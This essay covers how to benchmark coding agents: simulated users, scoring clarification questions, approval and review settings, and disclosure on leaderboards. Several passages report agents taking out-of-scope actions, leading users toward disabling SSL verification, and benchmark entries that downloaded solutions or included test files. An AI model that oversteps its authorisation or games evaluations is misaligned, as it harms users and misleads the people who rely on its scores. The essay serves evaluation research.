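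When an agent pauses to ask a question, the benchmark also needs to label whether the question was justified. Pochampally measures unnecessary questions as well as missing ones. Lim and Neo's judge counts an action as overeager if the agent clearly should have asked for confirmation first, but it does not assess excessive asking. That is fine for measuring overreach, but a developer who optimized for that score alone could end up with an agent that asks all the time. Tasks in which the user has clearly authorized everything would expose this, because any request for permission would be unnecessary.

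Some scoring even treats the question itself as misconduct. In Overeager-Bench's human check, annotators marked some requests as overeager because of how the agent phrased them, such as a leading question about whether it could disable SSL verification, a security check on network connections. Qu and colleagues suggest adding rules to detect such cases. I think this is a mistake for a score meant to count actions. Leading questions are worth recording because they may well get a careless "yes", but the security check stays on until someone answers.

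Pauses matter most when comparing bypass mode with review, because blocked agents sometimes stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex did this after 3 of the 7 denials, and each pause would end the run if no user were present. If a benchmark counts pauses as safe, the reviewer gets credit for preventing harm in all three cases, even if the blocked action was harmless. If pauses count as failures, the reviewer is penalized for unfinished work that the agent could have completed after a short reply from the user.

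## Building a test in which someone answers the agent

Giving the agent someone to ask lets a paused run continue, so a benchmark can measure where it leads. Most interactive benchmarks use a simulated user, which is a model that answers from a brief the agent can't see. The score then depends partly on what the brief contains and how freely the simulated user shares it.

### From customer service to code

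Simulated users were common in tests of customer-service agents before coding benchmarks adopted them. In τ-bench (2024), an agent handles requests such as retail returns under rules that require it to get the user's confirmation before making certain changes. Pochampally took 17 of the decisions in DelegationBench's written-policy tests from τ-bench's retail tasks.

Coding benchmarks use the simulated user mainly to supply missing facts. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortens the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and gives the full versions to a model that the agent can question. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) starts each task with a brief request based on the bug report's title, so the agent has to get the details through conversation.

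Other benchmarks give the user more to do. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the simulated user reveals requirements gradually, inspects the agent's work and asks for revisions. In *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the user edits the code while the agent is working on it.

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studies unclear requests with no user to answer the agent's questions. For each of 163 coding tasks, it lists what the original request left unstated, about 4.5 points on average. Failure to recover such requirements was the main problem in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the agent and model. In a test that does include a user, these lists would be good material for the user's brief.

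### Removing facts and writing the brief

Putting these methods together gives the following procedure:

1. Start with a task that agents can solve when they have all the facts. Otherwise a failure might have nothing to do with the missing information.
2. Remove one or more facts from the description. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, have a model rate how critical each fact is and how easily an agent could guess it, and favour facts that are critical and hard to guess.
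3. Write the brief. It contains the removed facts, the limits on what the agent may do, and a note of what the user doesn't know.
4. Run the task with no answers and again with all the facts supplied. Keep it only if agents fail the first way and succeed the second. For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues required at least one model to pass close to 90% of the time with the facts.
5. Keep some tasks complete, so that an agent that always asks doesn't look perfect.
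6. Tell the simulated user to answer only the question asked, to refuse actions outside the limits, and to say so when it doesn't know.
7. Log each question with its reply, the fact it matched and the step at which the agent asked. Record the simulator's model and prompt too, and keep both fixed for every agent.

Removing a fact from a request can accidentally create a different but complete task. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for a list of users aged 18 to 34 that loses its age range. An agent that returns every user has fulfilled the new request and had no reason to ask. The researchers use trial runs and a model's judgment to filter out such cases. They also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be harder for agents than a deletion, because agents often make a confident wrong guess instead of noticing that information is missing.

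The user should be available throughout the run, because many gaps in the agent's information become visible only after it has started work. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

### One task, from brief to score

Zhou and colleagues include a bug from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data. When someone imports a file of tab-separated values (TSV), the program strips spaces from the start and end of each value even when the `trimStrings` option is off. The fix must not change how the program imports comma-separated files (CSV).

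A developer could turn this into an interactive task by removing the mention of TSV. The agent would see only "Importing a file strips spaces at the start and end of values, even with `trimStrings` off. Please fix it." The developer would specify in the brief that only TSV imports should change. For this example, I have also added that the agent may not edit existing tests and that the user doesn't know which source file is at fault.

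| If the agent asks | The simulated user replies | The log records |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the fix should cover all separator-based imports | "No, only TSV. CSV must stay as it is." | Missing fact obtained |
| Whether it may change the existing CSV tests | "No, leave those alone." | Permission refused |
| Which source file contains the fault | "I don't know." | No missing fact targeted |
| For everything else it should know | "Please ask about something specific." | Question too broad |

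Hidden tests then check that TSV imports keep their spaces and CSV imports behave as before. If a solved task saves the user an hour and a question takes two minutes to answer, each question deducts 1/30 of the score for a solved task. An agent that asks only about the scope and passes the tests scores 1 − 1/30, or about 0.97. If it also asks which file contains the bug, it scores about 0.93.

An agent that guesses scores 0 if it wrongly changes CSV imports as well and 1 if it guesses correctly, which is slightly more than the agent that asked. On average, guessing scores higher than asking only if the guess is right more than 97% of the time, assuming the agent always succeeds once it has the answer.

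The trial runs matter here because an agent might work out the scope itself by testing both file types. If agents regularly do this, the fact isn't really missing and they don't need to ask about it.

### How much answers raise the score

King and Flanigan ran the same agent design on 50 tasks twice. In one condition, the simulated user answered normally, and in the other, every message got the reply "the user is not available."

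| Model | Solved without answers | Solved with answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 26% | 38% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 32% | 42% |

*Source: King and Flanigan.*

Each of the smaller gains is only five to seven tasks and could be partly chance, but all four models improved. The larger of the two GPT-5 models did slightly better than the smaller one when they worked alone, but clearly worse than it when they had a user to talk to.

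Results on HiL-Bench are much worse. Its typical coding task omits three to five facts, and the agent must obtain all of them to pass. The scores below count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts obtained (recall) | Questions on target (precision) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 4.7 |
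| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.8 |

*Source: Trinh and colleagues, coding tasks only.*

The all-or-nothing rule explains part of the collapse. An agent with an 80% chance of obtaining each of four facts would obtain all four only 41% of the time, if the chances are independent. But even the best of these models obtained barely a third of the facts, so they were also bad at asking. GPT-5.5, which Trinh and colleagues tested later, obtained 55% of the facts and solved 32% of the coding tasks.

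How much answers help an agent therefore depends heavily on how a benchmark's developers remove information. Ambig-SWE falls between these two benchmarks. When its prompt required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with the full bug reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates the gain without a simulated user. If an agent asks for something it needs, the benchmark replaces that run's result with the agent's average on the fully specified version of the task. Agent A, from the earlier example, asked on 20 of 100 tasks. If it solved 70% of the complete versions, it would get credit for 14 of those 20, for the same total of 70 as it got with real answers. This method takes few resources and avoids simulator errors, but it assumes that a single question brings out every missing fact, so I would treat the result as an upper estimate.

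### How often agents ask, and about what

Many models rarely ask for clarification unless told to. The models in Ambig-SWE didn't interact without an explicit instruction. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of workplace tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), agents asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, although most turns may not have needed it.

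The harness also affects the score. With the same simulated user available, GPT-5-mini solved 34.3% of the tasks in Dialogue-SWEBench in standard OpenHands, 54.2% in a version designed to resolve ambiguity with the user, and 58.8% in King and Flanigan's own agent, which keeps a list of details it still needs. *Ask or Assume* (2026) reports a similar benefit from separating the search for missing information from the coding. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified from 61.2% to 69.4%, and the system asked fewer questions on simple tasks.

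More questions don't always help. In one simple bug fix, GPT-5 sent the simulated user a long list of questions and got answers to only two. The most important question on the list was how the program should treat improper inputs, but GPT-5 didn't follow up on it. It wrote code that ignored such inputs, when the user wanted an error. GPT-5-mini asked two clear questions about the same task.

More recent agents still miss some kinds of information more than others. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents deliver on vague business requests, has 266 hidden points for agents to clarify. Across 18 systems, agents covered 72.6% of the points about business rules but only 56.6% of the points about what the data mean. Misreading a column can ruin a report as easily as missing a rule, so a benchmark should list recall for each type of fact as well as overall.

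### Charging for questions

If questions are free, the best strategy is to ask about everything. A simple correction is to subtract a charge for each question:

**net score = tasks solved − *k* × questions asked**

Here *k* is the cost of one question as a share of the value of a solved task, 1/30 in the OpenRefine example.

Suppose 100 tasks include 40 that each lack one fact. An agent solves 70% of tasks when it has all the facts and 20% when it has to guess. The table compares three ways of asking:

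| | Never asks | Asks selectively | Asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Missing facts obtained | 0 | 32 | 40 |
| Tasks solved | 50 | 66 | 70 |
| Precision | – | 80% | 4% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Net score (*k* = 1/30) | 50 | 64.7 | 36.7 |

If questions carry no penalty, the agent that asks ten per task has the highest score, 70, but its user would spend over 33 hours answering them. With the penalty, it scores below the agent that never asks. The selective agent scores higher than the one that asks ten per task as long as the penalty for each question is more than 1/240 of the credit for a solved task, or 15 seconds if a solved task saves an hour.

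Trinh and colleagues discourage excessive questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The score is 80% for the selective agent and under 8% for the one that asks about everything. But Ask-F1 doesn't measure whether the task succeeds, and it can rank agents differently from their pass rates. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models in the coding table, at 29.9%, but the highest pass rate.

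Opus 4.6 also does poorly on the net score. At 4.7 questions per task, it would ask 470 questions over 100 tasks, enough to offset 15.7 solved tasks. It solved at most 9.4 out of 100, even with three attempts at each. A user who values time this way would be better off if it hadn't asked any questions, partly because HiL-Bench gives no credit for obtaining two facts out of three.

I would therefore report the net score along with precision and recall. The net score indicates whether the questions were worth the user's time, and precision and recall help explain why. Requests for permission need separate counts, based on which actions the brief says require approval. Otherwise an agent that fails to ask before a dangerous deletion could make up the lost points by asking good questions about file formats.

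*CONTRA* (2026) compares methods under a limit of five questions, which prevents an agent from asking far too many but gives it no reason to ask fewer than five. *SWE-Together* (2026) counts the times the user has to correct the agent. A penalty for questions should also apply to corrections, since an agent can otherwise avoid it by not asking and leaving the user to find its mistakes.

### Where simulated users differ from people

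Simulated users are often given too much information. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the initial instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

In the main example from Liu and colleagues, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries failed payments. Most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, and the agent has to find it in the logs. If a benchmark's simulated user knows every requirement, the benchmark rewards agents for asking the user when they should investigate. Liu and colleagues give their simulated user only a partial understanding, which it updates when the delivered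 work causes visible problems.

A simulated user can also reveal more than the agent asked for. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests shopping and household tasks, any clarification request on an incomplete task reveals the whole original goal. This can test whether an agent notices that information is missing, but a pointless question gets the same help as a good one. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE knew which files needed changing, which a person reporting a bug often wouldn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of tasks when it obtained this information and 37.9% when it didn't, though the two groups of tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

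A stricter answering model leaks less information but can reject relevant questions. In HiL-Bench, the answering model matches each question to a list of missing facts and returns either a prewritten answer or "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, it recognized 91% of the relevant questions. If its errors are independent, an agent that asks four relevant questions has about a 31% chance of having at least one rejected. The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection still lowers the agent's precision.

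Simulators that write their own replies make other mistakes, such as claiming to have run code they can't run. King and Flanigan have the model check and revise each reply before sending it. Human raters found no errors in 97.5% of conversations with this step, compared with 82.5% without it. The step is worth including, but the raters checked the replies against the brief and the user's situation, not against what real users would have said.

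Real users are hard to simulate because they do more than answer the agent's questions. King and Flanigan report that an analysis of SWE-chat sessions found users corrected or rejected agents' output 44% of the time. Tan and colleagues found code changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. When their simulated user made an edit that conflicted with the task, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. These edits were deliberately wrong, so ordinary ones would probably do less damage, but a test whose simulated user only answers questions would not have measured this effect.

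Simulated users can also be too careful about granting permission, as in AuthorizationBench. Developers could run the test again with a simulator that approves out-of-scope actions at the rates measured in people.

The requests may be unrealistic too. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened bug reports with naturally vague ones and found that the real reports contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the fault. Agents could use those details to work out what was wrong, so tests that use the shortened reports probably overstate how much asking helps.

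SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT base their simulators on real coding sessions, which should make the simulated users' goals and manner more realistic. But each recording shows only how a person responded to one agent, so if another agent asks something new, the simulator still has to invent the reply.

### When to bring in people

Direct comparisons between simulated and real users are scarce, but a developer can run a small one by having people who know the projects answer 100 logged questions without seeing the simulator's replies. At two minutes per question, this takes a little over three hours. It shows how often people know the answer, how much extra information they reveal and how long they need. The estimate of how often people know the answer has a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points.

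The study is worth doing only if its result could change a decision. In the example with 100 tasks, the selective agent beats the agent that never asks even if real users can answer only 1 in 10 of its relevant questions, so a company choosing between those two doesn't need the study.

But suppose another agent asks 500 questions and obtains 38 of the 40 missing facts. It solves 69 tasks, and its net score is 52.3, slightly above the score of 50 for never asking. If real users knew only half of those 38 facts, its net score would fall to 42.8. In this case, three hours of people's time could prevent the wrong choice between asking and never asking.

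A small study is much less useful for ranking agents by pass rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 70% and 62%, researchers would need about 550 attempts per agent. If each attempt took 20 minutes of a developer's time, comparing two agents would take about 370 hours. It makes more sense to rank agents with the simulated user and spend people's time on checking its answers and measuring how much a question burdens the person answering it.

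## Reporting and comparing scores across approval settings

A score is useful to other people only if they know how the benchmark handled the agent's actions and questions. A developer publishing one can work in this order:

1. Write down the claim the score should support, and choose an approval setting that can support it.
2. Run a small pilot and read how the runs end, to see whether the agent asks questions or meets denials at all.
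3. Decide how to answer questions and how to count timeouts before the main runs start.
4. Attempt every task several times.
5. Publish the result of each attempt on each task, along with the details below.

| What to disclose | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Harness and version | An update changed which actions prompt, so two scores come from different rules |
| Approval setting, including allow, ask and deny rules and any reviewer's model | The model gets credit for restraint when a reviewer blocked its actions |
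| Exact text of any fixed reply, and the limit on replies | A "yes" authorizes an action that the benchmark then counts as out of scope |
| Instructions about asking or about scope | An agent told not to ask looks confident, or one told its limits looks restrained |
| What happens after a question or a denial | A sensible question looks like inability |
| Sandbox, network and credential limits | An agent looks safe because it could reach nothing harmful |
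| Number of questions and denials | An agent that needs constant attention looks independent |
| Time limits, and how timeouts count | Dropping slow runs raises the score, or a slow reviewer lowers it |

The Claude Code version matters even in bypass mode. For example, Anthropic says the setting that blocks file reads outside the working folders requires version 2.1.257 or later.

Sometimes the approval policy is a piece of code. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building harnesses, a tool call that no rule approves or denies normally goes to `canUseTool`, a function the developer writes. A developer who uses this function should publish it, because a short label can't describe what it does.

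Approval can also use up part of an agent's time limit. An automated reviewer that takes three seconds per action would spend 150 seconds checking 50 actions, which is half of the five-minute limit that most agents had in Overeager-Bench.

For a hypothetical test of 500 tasks with five attempts each, the whole disclosure could fit in one paragraph:

> The runs used Claude Code 2.1.283 in bypass mode, with no added rules. The prompt had no instructions about asking questions. The harness answered each question with "Nobody is available to answer. Stay within the original request.", at most three times per run. The container had no network access and no real credentials. Runs had a two-hour limit, and timeouts count as failures. In 2,500 runs, the agent asked 140 questions in 110 runs, the harness denied 6 calls, and 31 runs timed out.

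The counts at the end are probably the most useful part for judging the score. If an agent asked nothing and met no denials, the handling of questions and denials can't have affected its result. If it did ask, the counts show the most that answers could have changed its score. Suppose an agent solves 58% of tasks, and another 10% of its runs fail after ending with an unanswered question. With good answers, it would score between 58% and 68%. A second agent that scores 65% without asking anything is better for unattended work, but these numbers don't show which agent is better with a user present. If only 2% of the first agent's runs had ended that way, the second agent would be better in both settings.

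### Changing only the approval setting

To measure the effect of approval, a developer needs to run the same model and harness version on the same tasks, changing only the approval setting. This is difficult because switching modes can also change the sandbox, as in Codex, or how readily the model asks questions, as in Claude Code. The developer should keep the sandbox fixed and treat a comparison of auto mode with bypass mode as a test of auto mode as a whole, not just its reviewer.

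Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks once in bypass mode and once under automated review:

| | Passed under review | Failed under review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in bypass mode | 320 | 30 | 350 |
| Failed in bypass mode | 12 | 138 | 150 |
| Total | 332 | 168 | 500 |

The scores are 70.0% and 66.4%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. On 458 tasks the result was the same both times, so those tasks don't favor either setting. The exact McNemar test looks only at the other 42. If the setting made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to pass only in bypass mode or only under review, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 is

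*p* = 2 × [C(42, 0) + C(42, 1) + … + C(42, 12)] ÷ 2⁴² ≈ 0.008

where C(42, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasks out of 42. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.1 to 6.1 points.

A reader with only the two totals would have to treat them as results from unrelated sets of tasks. The same 3.6-point gap would then give a *p*-value of about 0.22, which is no real evidence of a difference. This is the main reason to publish results for each task.

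Qu and colleagues used this test in their experiment on stating what the user had consented to. With GLM-4.6, the agent went out of scope in 13 of the 76 scenarios only when the prompt lacked the statement. There were no scenarios where the reverse happened, so *p* = 2 ÷ 2¹³, or about 0.0002. With Sonnet 4.6, the agent went out of scope in 12 scenarios without the statement and 3 with it. The researchers cautiously assumed that none of the 3 were among the 12, which gives *p* = 0.035. If all 3 had been, *p* would have been 0.004.

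A single run of each approval setting is rarely enough to compare them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. The score for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was over 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

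If chance affects each task independently, an agent with that much variation would get different results on more than 100 of the 500 tasks between two identical runs. The example's count of 42 such tasks is therefore optimistic. If 65 tasks had passed only in bypass mode and 47 only under review, the difference would still be 3.6 points, but the *p*-value would be about 0.11. With five runs of each setting, the standard deviation of the difference would fall from about 2.1 points to just under 1, and a 3.6-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

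Repeated runs also protect against problems that affect a whole run at once, such as a slow connection to the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* recommends running at several times of day and on several days. The developer should alternate between the settings, since an outage could otherwise affect only one of them. The analysis should count each task once, using its pass rate under each setting, because five attempts at each of 500 tasks are not 2,500 independent tests.

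Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. An agent that averages 70% might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might have a 70% chance of solving each task. With five attempts per task, the first agent would solve 70% of the tasks on every attempt, and the second only about 17%. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting the share of tasks solved on every attempt, called pass^k, alongside the average. This share may matter more than the average to someone who leaves an agent to work overnight.

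Finally, the developer should read the logs of the tasks whose results changed. If the reviewer caused the lower score, the logs of many of the 30 tasks that passed only in bypass mode should contain a denial. If only five do, something else probably explains most of the difference.

### What leaderboards and system cards disclose

Current leaderboards report cost in detail but include very little about approval. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists each entry's model, reasoning effort, harness, tokens and cost, along with a score and its margin for variation between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code leads with 64.8% (±3.1), while GPT-6 Astra in Codex has 58.2% (±2.8). The list omits the harness version and approval setting. It also has no entry for Opus 5.5 in Codex or for Astra in Claude Code, so readers can't tell how much of the 6.6-point lead comes from the model.

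The underlying records fill some of these gaps. One public job record on Harbor's site shows Terminal-Bench runs with Claude Code 2.1.123 and Codex 0.125.0. It lists the attempts, errors and timeouts for each task but has no column for questions or denials. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 timed out in three of five attempts but passed all five, presumably because it had already done the necessary work. Counting every timeout as a failure would therefore change the score.

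Readers have to check the launch code to find the approval setting. An example in the Terminal-Bench documentation starts Claude Code without an interactive session and approves seven tools in advance, including shell commands and file edits. This setup uses a standing allow rule rather than bypass mode, but a leaderboard entry would look the same either way.

Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* sets out the rules for entries to Terminal-Bench 2.1. Developers must run at least five attempts per task and may not change the time or resource limits. They also submit a short file naming the agent, the models and the organizations behind them. Adding one line for the approval setting and another for the reply to the agent's questions would take almost no extra work.

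Developers may also have to provide full logs, but only for attempts that passed. The Terminal-Bench team introduced this rule for version 2.0 after it found agents downloading solutions from the internet and one entry that included the test files. The rule is sensible for preventing cheating, but it doesn't cover most of the logs that would show how approval affected the score, because an agent that stops with an unanswered question usually fails the task. Submitting a job does make that job public, however.

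SWE-bench's official submissions are in a public repository, but readers have to check the individual submission and the harness's code to learn whether the harness sent a "continue" message. Scale AI's leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, uses a standardized harness. According to the coding-tool company Morph, a footnote there marks the top three entries as runs with mini-SWE-agent, so readers can easily miss even which harness was used.

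The best recent example of disclosure involves a safety classifier rather than an approval setting. Anthropic's June system card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5's classifier sometimes hands a task to the weaker Opus 4.8 partway through (R&D World, 2026), which happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts (Digital Applied, 2026). If these handovers account for the whole gap, they lowered the success rate in those attempts by about 18 percentage points.

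A company could report approval in the same way, with one score in bypass mode, one under automated review, and the share of attempts in which the reviewer blocked an action. Anthropic also has two configurations to compare in its newer models, since its September *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards.

Published details about computing resources can be more precise than those about approval settings. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the harness, the 445 attempts, the token budget and the amount of memory at which the system stops a container. Those details don't show what the harness did if the model asked a question.

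### How much other choices change a score

Approval is only one of many possible explanations for a difference between two scores. Others include computing resources and faulty tasks. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits, and ran a similar test on SWE-bench with up to five times the usual memory. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and compared 19 agents before and after fixing those faults.

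Different evaluators also publish different scores for the same model. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's figures and about 81% in Anthropic's, which come from mini-SWE-agent. GPT-6 Astra's scores hardly differ. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports 87.3% with the Terminus 2 harness, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports 87.4% with Codex.

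| What changed | Benchmark | Difference in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: repeated runs of one setup | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2–6.0 |
| Memory, up to five times the usual amount | SWE-bench | 1.5 |
| Computing resources, strict limits to none | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 |
| Corrections to faulty tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1 | Up to 12 |
| Safeguard that hands over to a weaker model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 3.7 |
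| Evaluator and harness, GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | About 7 |
| Evaluator and harness, GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.1 |

*Sources: Bjarnason and colleagues; Anthropic; Buchanan and colleagues; R&D World; Vals AI; Snorkel AI.*

An approval effect of 3.6 points would be undetectable among these. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about approval by comparing a bypass score from one company with a reviewed score from another. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That threshold is based on computing resources alone, so it should be higher when the approval settings are also unknown.

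A change that raises or lowers every score doesn't necessarily change which agent comes first. After Buchanan and colleagues fixed the tasks, the order of the agents stayed almost the same (rank correlation 0.96). In September 2025, the makers of the agent OB-1 had to resubmit their results because they had used the wrong time limits. With the correct limits, OB-1 again came first, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). Approval settings are more likely to change the order because some agents ask for approval far more often than others, as in the earlier two-agent example.

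Developers can now tell from Terminal-Bench's version number which old results they can keep. If the first number changes, they have to run the agents again. If the second changes, they only have to rescore the old runs, and if the third changes, the old scores still hold. A new approval setting should count as a reason to run the agents again, because the agent may get a different reply partway through, and rescoring can't show what it would have done next.

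### Several measures or one score

Pochampally recommends reporting five things separately when testing whether agents ask at the right time:

1. How often the model agrees with people, with unnecessary questions and missing questions counted separately.
2. Whether its decision changes when one important feature of a scenario changes.
3. How much its answers vary when the test asks the same thing in different formats.
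4. What it does when it has to act with tools, including whether its questions are about permission or information.
5. Whether its action matches the intended one, based on people's review of a sample.

DelegationBench gives good reasons to report these measures separately. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human labels more than any other model, but raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 relevant pairs. Changing the question format moved Claude Opus 4.8's rate of acting by at most 4.2 percentage points and GPT-OSS-20B's by as much as 52.5. The fifth measure matters because automatic scoring can be far too strict. A program that required every detail of a tool call to match accepted 600 of 1,011 calls, a much smaller share than the human reviewers accepted.

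The fourth measure is the most important for a coding benchmark. The third matters mainly for tests that ask a model to assess a proposed action. Developers could get most of the benefit by reporting tasks solved, out-of-scope actions, necessary and unnecessary questions, and pauses.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for evaluating the test itself. The checklist covers whether a task requires the ability it is supposed to measure, whether the scoring identifies success correctly, and whether the developers report the benchmark's limits. The paper reports that τ-bench counted some empty responses as successes. Counting a run that stopped to ask for approval as a safe completion would be a similar mistake in a safety benchmark. Reporting five measures doesn't help if the scoring program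 has a fault like this, so developers need advice on both testing and reporting.

There is still a reasonable case for a single score. A company choosing one agent must eventually weigh the measures against each other, and a long list lets every vendor advertise the measure on which it leads. A plain pass rate isn't neutral either, because it gives questions and out-of-scope actions a weight of zero.

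A single score works well when the use is specific enough to set the weights. The net score from the previous section, for example, depends on how much a user's time is worth. A company whose agent works overnight would subtract nothing for questions but a lot for an out-of-scope deletion. Developers should therefore choose one main score for a stated use before they see the results, and publish the separate measures so others can apply their own weights.

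### Which setting supports which claim

Someone judging a published score should check whether the test's approval setting can support the claim in the announcement. If the announcement doesn't mention approval, the score is at best evidence of what the agent can do unattended.

Bypass mode is the best test of a model's restraint, but developers who only have logs from reviewed runs can still estimate that restraint from the actions the agent attempted. If the prompt and sandbox are the same, the agent sees much the same thing before the first block as it would in bypass mode. The share of runs with an out-of-scope attempt up to and including the first block is therefore a fair estimate of the share in bypass mode, though it will be somewhat low if the reviewer also blocks many harmless actions early on.

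| Claim | Setting that can support it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do the work unattended | The setting planned for unattended use, with nobody answering questions | Tasks solved on average and in every attempt, with pauses listed separately |
| The agent works well with a user | The setting that user would choose, with a simulated user whose answers people have checked | Tasks solved, questions asked and the net score |
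| The model stays within its authority | Bypass mode in a closed sandbox, with no more stated limits than users normally give | Runs with an out-of-scope action, by harness, with pauses listed separately |
| The product is safe to deploy | The product's normal settings, with its own reviewer and sandbox, or with people whose catch rate is known | Out-of-scope actions that ran, harmless actions blocked and tasks completed |
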